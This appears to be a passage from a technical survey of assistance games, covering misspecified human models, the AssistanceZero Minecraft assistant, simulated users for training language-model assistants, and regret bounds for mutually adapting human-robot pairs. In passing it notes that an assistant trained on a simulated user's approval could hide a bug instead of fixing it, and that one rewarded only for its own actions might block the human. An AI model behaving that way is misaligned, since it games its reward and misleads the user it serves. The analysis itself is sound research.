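Hadfield-Menell repeated the test with ten versions of the human, combining five ways of choosing, from error-free to quite random, with or without a bias toward waiting. The bias gave the human an extra reward of 0.25 each time it waited. Pairs again did much better when the human signalled, and errors and biases did less harm. The success rates in the first test are averages over robots with different human models, so they show the value of a human who teaches, but not whether a robot should assume that the human will teach. They fit Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should make robots easier to teach, even if that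 means making them simpler.

### When small errors stay small

No human model will be exactly right, but a small error does limited harm within a single short game. Suppose that at every point in the game, the model's probability for any set of actions is within ε of the true probability. Then over T human moves, the person and the model behave differently with probability at most Tε. If the best and worst possible total scores differ by G, any robot's expected score with the person is within TεG of its expected score with the model.

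The robot that does best with the model therefore earns at most 2TεG less than the best robot for the person, because the designer may have overrated the first robot by TεG and underrated the second by as much. Suppose people press the right labelled button 80% of the time, but the designer models them as doing so 85% of the time. The loss in one round is then at most 0.1. If the tray is worth 0.82, the robot wrongly brings a single drink instead of the tray and loses 0.02. With a 5% error at each of twenty moves, however, the bound is too loose to rule out even the largest possible loss.

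Researchers who study reward inference ask how wrong the robot's estimate of θ can be, which is a harder question. The error matters when the robot will later use the estimate in a different setting. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both negative and positive results.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, then for any set of recordings and any human model, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the human's probabilities only at the exact angles in the recordings. These changes are narrow spikes that hardly affect the overall behaviour but determine which θ fits the recordings best. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely in practice.

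The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the action's log-probability must fall off at least as fast as a parabola whose steepness is set by a constant c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If c is 4 and D is 0.02, the typical error in θ is at most 0.1. Halving that limit requires cutting D to a quarter.

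Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose there are four actions and rewards of at most 1, and the model uses a discount factor of 0.90 for a person whose factor is 0.89. The bound on D is then about 7.3. For comparison, if a person always takes the same action and the model chooses at random, D is only 1.4. The theory therefore shows that better models lower the limit on the error, but not that the error will be small.

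Their experiments were more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation of these players, the robot's estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved. This was an easy case because the reward had only one unknown number.

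Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two values of θ is a poor measure of error. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but not what the person wants, while two sets of tiny rewards can be close together and rank every policy in opposite orders. They instead compare how two reward functions rank policies, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.5 is already a very large error. By this measure:

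- No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error when people depart slightly from it.
- Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to an error of at least 0.5. The same is true of any error in how the model says the world works.
- The Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, a result from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).
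- Exact optimality cannot guarantee a very small error even when the model is right, because reward functions with the same best policies may rank the other policies differently.

The result about discounting relies on rewards that cancel out over time. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't affect the behaviour of a person with discount factor γ, because the additions cancel from one step to the next. If the person's discount factor is lower by 0.01, then 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. If Φ reaches 1,000, the leftover is as large as 10, which can outweigh an ordinary reward of 1.

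These are worst cases over a huge range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of them, provided it still contains the true reward. In an assistance game, the designer chooses the range. If the only possible goals are four recipes that lead to clearly different behaviour, a slight error in the human model will not make one recipe look like another.

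Their measure also ignores how much the person cares. Someone with a very slight preference for tea behaves almost like someone with a very slight preference for coffee, so a small error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Their measure counts this as a large error, but the wrong drink makes almost no difference to J for this person. The result about β has the opposite limitation, because it assumes that the robot has seen enough to know the person's policy exactly. After a single button press, a wrong β can still make the robot leave the tray behind.

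### Checks before deployment

A designer can test the model's predictions on people whose recordings were not used to fit it. The test should not rely only on held-out actions from the same people, because a model can learn their habits and still predict other people poorly. The people asked to teach in Milli and Dragan's data differed widely from one another.

The designer should also check how often the robot infers the right goal, because a model that predicts actions better can infer goals worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of nine recorded actions. People with goal 1 take action x₁ twice and x₂ once, and people with goal 2 take x₂ twice and x₃ four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second model swaps the frequencies of x₂ and x₃ for goal 2, so it gives the recorded actions a quarter of the probability that the first model does.

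Yet the second model is better at inferring goals. If the robot's prior gives both goals equal probability, the exact model leaves it undecided after x₂, while the second makes it two-thirds sure of goal 2, which is the goal in two of the three cases. The second model does better because goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1 in the recordings, and the model's error happens to compensate for the equal prior. A designer who finds such a result should check the prior too.

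Another test pairs each candidate robot with several human models, including some it was not designed for, and tabulates the scores, as in the block game. The models should include literal and pedagogic humans, with various error rates and any likely biases. If the designer knows roughly how common each type is, the robot with the highest weighted average is the best choice. If not, a cautious choice is the robot with the highest worst-case score. In the block game, that is the literal robot, with 1.6 against 1.2.

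Finally, the robot needs a way to notice human actions that none of the goals it considers can explain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that a robot that sees such an action would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. A simple way to build this in is to add a hypothesis, "none of these goals", under which every action is equally likely.

Suppose the robot gives the "none of these" hypothesis a 10% chance and splits the rest equally between tea and coffee, and a person keeps alternating between the two labelled buttons. If the robot assumes that someone who wants tea or coffee presses the right button 80% of the time, the chance of "none of these" rises to 21% after four presses, 40% after eight and 62% after twelve. The robot can then stop guessing and ask. Without the extra hypothesis, it would return to 50% tea and 50% coffee after every second press and never consider that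 the person might want soup.

This check misses cases in which a wrong goal explains the behaviour well. If a cup hides the tea button, someone who wants tea may press "coffee", just as someone who wants coffee would. To find such errors, the designer has to ask people in trials whether they got what they wanted.

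## Training assistants against simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the fixed-human approach to a game far too large for exact methods. It has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The researchers recorded people playing, built a human model from the recordings, trained an assistant in the robot's role to respond to that model, and tested the assistant with other people.

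### The building game

Two players build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 possible actions, although few are available at any moment.

The hidden parameter θ is a complete blueprint of the house, which only the human sees. The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier study, and the houses used for testing never appear in training.

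The reward depends on how many blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house. Both players gain 1 for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. Some useful work, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, requires little knowledge of θ, while decorating the house requires much more.

### Why the standard algorithm learned to do nothing

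Fixing the human model turns the game into an assistance POMDP. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common method for solving large problems of this kind. It plays many games and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without building an explicit model of the goal or of the other player. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it built 0% of the house as an assistant that couldn't see it.

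An action with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should build only when p is above 1/2. An untrained network acts almost at random, so nearly every block it places or breaks is wrong. The clearest pattern in its early rewards is that building loses points and doing nothing does not. If the assistant stops building, it gets little evidence about when building would earn points.

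Laidlaw and colleagues also attribute PPO's difficulty to noise in the reward. The shared reward includes points from the human's actions, which the assistant hardly controls, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. PPO has to use this one noisy signal to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions.

They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best version built 7% of the house. But rewarding only the assistant's own actions changes the game, because the assistant may gain by keeping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

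### Predicting the house, then planning

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. A chess program knows what each move does. The assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what its own actions are worth, because both depend on θ. The network therefore produces four outputs from the history of the game:

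- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- probabilities for the human's next action.

The predictions about the house serve as an approximate belief over θ. They consist of ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, whereas no computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. These numbers are enough to calculate an action's expected reward because the number of blocks left to fix is a sum over locations.

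Before each action, the search runs many short simulations (100 in training and 20 in the tests). Each one works as follows:

1. Pick an assistant action that has a high estimated value, or that the search has seldom tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprints.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search. Estimate the value of that history with the network, and use the result to update the scores of the actions that led there.

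After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the true blueprint and the human's actual actions. The training program can use the blueprint because it generated the game. The network therefore gets direct feedback on its predictions of the blueprint at every step, even when the assistant builds nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the algorithm with a human model that imitates people, over 1,000 games:

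| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search at test time and used only the network's action probabilities, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play. The network did need memory. A version that saw only the current step built nothing useful, since most of the evidence about θ comes from the human's earlier actions.

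### Eight models of a human builder

To choose a human model, the researchers recorded 18 games by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped. They then compared eight models:

- Two reward-based models learned by trial and error to build houses efficiently. One used PPO with added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero.
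- Three imitation models learned to predict people's actions from the solo games, the assisted games or both.
- Three combined models used one of the imitation models to suggest actions and a tree search to choose among them. This method is called piKL.

The table shows the two reward-based models and, for the other types, the version that learned from all 18 games:

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
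|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action that a person building alone took. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000.

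The reward-based models build far faster than the people they are meant to simulate, finishing about 80% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. The imitation models predict single actions best but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover. Adding planning to imitation brings the speed close to that of people and makes the predictions only slightly worse. The designer still has to decide how far the search may depart from the imitated habits, because the combined model builds faster than people with too much freedom and more slowly with too little.

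Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant for each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. They used the combined model that had learned from all the games for the remaining tests. This simulated human completed 90% of a house in 245 building actions when it worked alone. With an assistant trained for it, the simulated human took 179 building actions and the pair completed 93% of the house. The assistant built 26 of those 93 percentage points.

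In the same paper's formal definition, the human's policy depends only on the current state and θ, but the imitation models also have a memory and take the person's previous action as an input. Removing the memory raised the prediction error from 1.89 to 2.13, and removing the previous action raised it to 2.40. A memory also lets a single model represent people with different levels of skill, because earlier actions reveal how skilled the builder is. AssistanceZero can handle a human model that depends on past actions because its network predicts the human's next action from the whole history.

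The combined model's search plans ahead as if the assistant will do nothing. The simulated human may have picked up habits from the assisted games, but it does not choose actions to teach the assistant, so it is close to a literal human.

### The test with people

Sixteen people each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

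The imitation-trained assistant's training followed the early stages of training a language model. It first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint hidden, and then learned from the recordings of the experienced helper. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for this second stage but had only nine games of a person helping, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well imitation would work with plenty of data.

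On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The ratings are imprecise because there were so few participants, but the 1.4-point gap between the two trained assistants is much larger than the 90% margins of error, which are 0.3 to 0.5 points.

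Participants were most impressed by how the assistant used corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and it doesn't require a human who is trying to teach. Suppose a wall is four blocks high, and the assistant thinks the blueprint is equally likely to show three or four. A person who wants three breaks a top block on a given step with probability 0.3, and a person who wants four does so by mistake with probability 0.01. After one broken block, the probability that the wall should be three high is

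0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01) ≈ 97%.

If the person leaves the wall alone for five steps, the probability falls to 15%. The person is only repairing the house, but the repairs depend on θ and so give evidence about it.

An assistant trained as a best response to a mostly literal simulated human gave real people useful help in a large game, without optimising the human's policy or having the players agree on a code. This weakens the case for joint optimisation in tasks where ordinary work reveals a lot about the goal, though the researchers didn't train a joint pair for comparison. People rated the human expert higher than the assistant, so there is room for improvement, which could come from a better human model, a better solver or signals that people would have to learn.

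### From building blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for applying the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, θ would be a written description of a task, and a language model would play the user. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user to give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

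Other researchers had already built something similar without calling it an assistance game. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, started from the observation that standard training rewards each reply on its own. A clarifying question looks unhelpful by that measure, because it leaves the task unfinished. They instead scored a reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, by

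MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(whole conversation; g) ],

where the average runs over simulated continuations. R adds up success at the task and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. In the terms of an assistance game, g is θ, the simulated user is the fixed human model, and MR is the expected total reward after an action. To save computation, the simulation looks only a few turns ahead, and two turns gave a good balance of benefit and cost.

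GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The scores in simulation were:

| Assistant | Documents: similarity to target text | Code: tests passed | Maths: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model with instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
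| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

In one coding task, the user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM began with a question about which method the user wanted.

CollabLLM's tendency to ask for clarification carried over to a new set of questions, including clear ones that didn't need it. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and about 4% for GPT-4o.

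In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with one of three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants took longest with the third assistant, a model instructed to ask questions. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Many training environments now follow this pattern. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes some of them, including *UserRL*, which uses language models as simulated users for tasks such as clarifying a request, persuading someone and planning a trip.

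### How much the choice of simulated user matters

In all these systems the simulated user is the human model, so the assistant may learn to suit a user who doesn't behave like a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

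283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, as in a cross-play test. Judges scored the conversations out of 100:

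| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned user, built from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a role-playing user looks excellent when tested only with that user. The assistant trained with the more realistic, fine-tuned user did at least as well in that test, so in this experiment there was no trade-off between performing well with one user and with the other. When both assistants were tested with the fine-tuned user, the gap between them grew as conversations got longer.

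Making the role-playing user more varied helped but did not close the gap with the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers gave the role-playing user real opening messages and, in another version, personas such as an impatient user. On a benchmark of real requests, the original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the best role-playing version raised this to 57.7%, and training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the score to 64.8%. The fine-tuned simulator helped most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in maths and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

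CollabLLM also used a role-playing user, and real people did prefer the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues modelled their study on CollabLLM, but the two differ in their starting models, rewards and ways of collecting ratings. Role-play can therefore produce a better assistant, but it isn't guaranteed to. Both studies trained models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the gains may differ in size for those models.

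A simulated user fine-tuned on WildChat learns from recordings of people reacting to older assistants. As training changes the assistant, it gives replies that no one in the recordings had to answer, and Suh and colleagues warn that the simulated user may stop being realistic. The Minecraft researchers reduced this problem by recording people both alone and with a helper.

### How simulated users differ from people

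Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured how simulated users differ from real ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests about flights or shop orders from a customer played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched those people. The score combines style, the way customers give information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against each other.

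The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their information at the start and were rarely unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly adapted, whereas people would complain. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale.

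The simulated user's early disclosure may do the most harm in training. If the simulated user has already explained everything, the assistant's best response is never to ask questions, and it will be unprepared for a person who leaves something out.

A benchmark's success rate does not show this fault. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The simulated users' most common fault was disclosing information too early (480 cases). This changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, and in many settings the rate went up. Users who strayed from their goal were rarer (134 cases) but lowered the rate by about 52 points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that switching the simulated user from one version of Claude Sonnet to another changed an agent's success rate by nearly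 9 points.

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, and fine-tuning on real chats didn't guarantee success either. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' scale. It is a small model, and its training data came from people chatting freely rather than customers with a set task. Its low score is consistent with the results of Suh and colleagues if a simulator needs data from the kind of conversation the assistant will have. The human benchmark also has a weakness, because the participants were acting out written instructions and had no personal stake in the flights or orders they discussed.

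### When the simulated user also gives the marks

A simulated user can supply the reward as well as the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on WildChat to write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. People often rephrase a request without saying that the previous answer failed, so their messages alone don't show all of their dissatisfaction.

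WildChat doesn't contain these private thoughts, so the researchers used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate plausible ones for the training data. They then checked the simulators against 909 conversations that real users had rated. The smallest simulator had a correlation of 0.38 with these ratings, compared with 0.24 for a similar model that was only instructed to act as a user.

The researchers next trained a small assistant to maximise the simulator's ratings. The share of requirements it met on a benchmark rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulator but a separate judge raised the share to 41.1% and took more than twice as much computation. A language model did the final marking, and the researchers did not test the assistants with people.

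This design uses the simulated person's approval as the reward, which gives up a safeguard of the assistance game, where approval is only evidence about θ. Naous and colleagues also restrict the assessments to things a user could notice. That makes the simulator more realistic, but an assistant that hides a bug from the user can get as much reward as one that fixes it. The hidden tests that Laidlaw and colleagues propose would distinguish between the two.

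Simulated users can miss even visible failures. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. Two agents encountered the same fault in an image tool. One delivered image files, while the other delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user gave both similar approval.

### Assistance games for language models

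In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) explicitly apply the assistance game to language models. They argue that the standard definition fits conversation badly because it assumes a single, fixed θ from a known set. For example, someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" only when asked. They replace θ with a set of written goals that can grow, shrink or change. A language model proposes goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs to estimate which are most plausible. They do not claim that this method finds an optimal policy.

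*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* follows the original approach more closely. Its method, REVOIR, fixes a user policy and approximately solves the resulting assistance POMDP during the conversation, without training the assistant. Unlike earlier work on clarifying questions, it also allows for the user correcting a wrong answer without being asked.

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure what a request means. The right result is worth 1, and asking costs 0.1. If the user can't correct a mistake, asking earns 0.9 and acting earns 0.7. If the user can correct it at a cost of 0.1, acting at once earns

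0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97,

so the assistant should act. If undoing the mistake costs 0.5, acting earns only 0.85 and the assistant should ask. In tests on ambiguous questions with one small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. Reasoning models without the method rarely asked, and giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason generally made it ask even less.

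In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The researchers gave REVOIR a different user model from the one that simulated the user, so these results don't depend on a perfect human model. However, REVOIR plans only one question or correction ahead, and the researchers haven't yet tested it with real users.

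*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant on existing human text or code, without simulating users or guessing their goals. The assistant learns to write only the parts that are easy to predict and to leave the decisions to the person. It can type the boilerplate of a program, but its training gives it no incentive to ask what the program is for.

*GTAlign* (2025) comes closer to the joint solution. The language model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user, and aims for the outcome that is best for both. In one example, a vague question with a direct answer is worth 2 to the user and 1 to the model, while a detailed question with an answer and a follow-up question is worth 3 to each. This is not an assistance game, because the user and the model have separate payoffs, but it has the same difficulty as a joint optimal pair, since the model can choose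 only its own reply and the better outcome also requires the user to write a detailed question.

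## When human and assistant adapt to each other over repeated interaction

A simulated user behaves the same way in the thousandth conversation as in the first, but a person who uses an assistant every day learns which requests it misinterprets and which wording works, and adapts. The person's policy then depends on the robot's, so a robot trained as a best response to new users may be a poor match for the same people a month later.

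If the robot also learns during use, each player is adapting to a policy that keeps changing. Suppose a person in the button game presses red for tea, and the robot reads red as coffee. After the first wrong drink, both switch codes, so they are still mismatched. If both keep switching after every mistake, the robot never brings the right drink. If only one of them switched, their codes would match after one mistake.

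Without a fixed human policy π̂ᴴ, a designer can no longer rank robots by the score J(π̂ᴴ, πᴿ), but can still ask how much the pair loses over many rounds compared with using the best pair of policies from the start. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found the first efficient algorithms that limit this loss.

### Regret against the best pair in hindsight

The game lasts T rounds. In round t, the human learns their goal θₜ and acts. The robot sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal may change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The robot sees the reward for the response it gave but never learns what another response would have earned.

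The measure of success is assistance regret:

α · max over πᴴ and πᴿ of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ).

The first sum is what the players would have earned with the best single pair of policies, chosen after seeing all the goals. The second is what they earned while learning. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the first sum they have to match. If the best pair would have earned 100 in the button game and the players earned 70, their regret is 30 when α is 1 and −7 when α is 0.63. An algorithm succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, because any average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

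With five human actions, five robot actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ = 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Once a solver has fixed the robot's policy, it can pick the best human action for each goal separately, as in the modified Bellman update, so it has to search only the 5⁵ = 3,125 robot policies. But with twenty actions each, there are 20²⁰ robot policies, or about 10²⁶.

### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

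To search such a large space, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the robot's policy as a menu. Each item on the menu pairs a button with the robot's response to it, and for each goal the human picks the item that earns the most. The value of a menu S for goal θ is therefore

V_θ(S) = max of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) over the items in S.

Adding an item never lowers this value, and it adds less to a long menu than to a short one. For someone who wants tea, an item worth 1 adds 1 to an empty menu, but only 0.3 to a menu that already offers a tray worth 0.7. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximate methods exist for maximising them, even when each button can appear on the menu only once.

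The method first solves an easier problem in which a button can be split between several responses, in fractions that add up to 1. It then picks one response per button at random, using the fractions as probabilities, which can lose some value. Suppose one fifth of each of five buttons goes to a response that suits a certain goal. In the easier problem, that goal is fully served, because the five fifths add up to 1. But if the random choices are independent, the chance that none of the five buttons gets a response that suits the goal is (4/5)⁵, or 33%. If the same total is spread evenly over more buttons, this chance rises towards 1/e, about 37%. The method therefore guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

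No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. (RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes.) The proof uses a game in which the buttons are only signals. Suppose the robot can bring one of many prepared trays, and each tray suits certain tastes. With k buttons, the best robot policy offers the k trays that together suit the most tastes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of its best value is NP-hard. If a learning algorithm had a better guarantee, one could run it on randomly drawn tastes until its average regret was small, then test the policies it had used. One of them would probably exceed 63% of the best value, so this would be a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem.

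This limit applies to the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better in an ordinary game. How useful the guarantee is depends on the alternative. With ten equally likely drinks and ten buttons, a robot that ignores the buttons earns 0.1 per round, while a robot with the guarantee earns at least about 0.63 in the long run. With two drinks, and people who press the expected button 80% of the time, a designer who has watched them can build a robot that earns 0.8 from the first round.

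### One player changes rarely and the other keeps up

The algorithms avoid the endless switching in the button game by giving the players different roles. In each round, the human runs an algorithm on all the past goals to choose a policy for both players, then follows the human's half. The researchers designed this algorithm to rarely change the policy. The robot doesn't know the chosen policy, so it has to learn from rewards how to respond to each button, and relearn after every change.

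Their central lemma splits the total regret into two main parts:

- how far the algorithm's chosen pairs fall short of the benchmark;
- how much the robot loses while it catches up with changes.

The robot runs a separate copy of a standard learning method for each button. This method loses at most about √(T × p) over T rounds if the best response changes p times. The human's algorithm changes its choice about √T times, so the second part is about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). This is the larger of the two parts, so it sets the rate for the whole game. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round falls as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

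A shared code speeds this up. Before play, the players draw a random sequence of button presses as an alarm. When the human's policy changes, the human enters the alarm and then spells out the robot's new policy, also in button presses. With five actions each and a million rounds, the alarm takes 18 presses and the new policy takes 5. Those 23 presses carry no information about what the human wants, but afterwards the robot knows exactly how to respond. The regret falls to about T^(1/2), so halving the average loss takes only four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on that rate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach it without agreeing on a code first.

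These rates describe the very long run. If each player has five actions and the theorem's unstated constant is 1, the bound for players without a code stays above T, the number of rounds, until they have played more than 200 billion rounds. Until then, the bound doesn't rule out losing everything. With the code, the figure is about 80 million rounds. The algorithms may learn much faster than their bounds guarantee, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

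### What the person would have to do

The human policy in the theorem is implausible for a real person. The person has to know what every response would earn for every goal, including responses the robot has never given. They also have to remember all their past goals, run a randomised optimisation on them every round, and press whichever button it selects. Their policy depends only on their own past goals, so they never react to the robot, and only the robot adapts to its partner.

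The theorem also requires that the goals not depend on what the robot does. This rules out common cases, such as a person whose choice of lunch depends on what the robot brought yesterday. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the requirement is necessary if the goals can respond in the worst possible way. Suppose there are three drinks but only two buttons. In each round, an opponent who knows how the players choose can pick a drink that they will get right with probability at most 1/2. The best fixed pair of policies in hindsight gets at least two thirds of the drinks right, so the players do worse than that pair by at least 1/6 per round on average, however long they play. People don't choose what they want in order to make the robot fail, so the real loss may be far smaller, but no theorem bounds it.

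The robot's half is easier to use because the robot needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round, and its guarantee holds for other human algorithms too. If a person keeps the same habits for long stretches and changes them for reasons unrelated to the robot, the robot's average loss relative to the best response to each stretch shrinks over time. The designer doesn't need to model the human but does need a reward signal. A real assistant would probably have to use ratings, which measure approval rather than the outcome itself. The comparison with the best response loses its meaning if the robot's actions change the person's habits, since other responses would have produced other habits.

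### People who are still finding out what they like

In the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that the human knows θ from the start of each round. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the player can learn only by trying them. Here the human suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and only the human sees the reward.

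Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which a person has tea or coffee every morning. One drink gives them a reward of 1 and the other 0, but they have tried neither. Making the drink themselves reduces their reward by 0.1. If they already knew which they liked, the robot should watch what they make on the first day and make the same drink every day after. But if they don't know, they pick at random on the first day, the robot keeps repeating that choice, and they average 0.5 a day, less than the 0.9 they would soon get without the robot. The best robot makes a drink on the first day so that the person can find out what they like, lets them make their own on the second so that it can see their choice, and then makes that drink every day, which gives them 1 a day from then on.

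Chan and colleagues prove that the same problem arises more generally. If a person knows the best option and suggests it more often than any other, a robot that picks the most frequent suggestion makes only finitely many mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. But if the person is still learning and always suggests whatever has worked best so far, the same robot can lock both of them into an inferior option. The robot can prevent this by trying every option less and less often over time, and otherwise following the most frequent suggestion.

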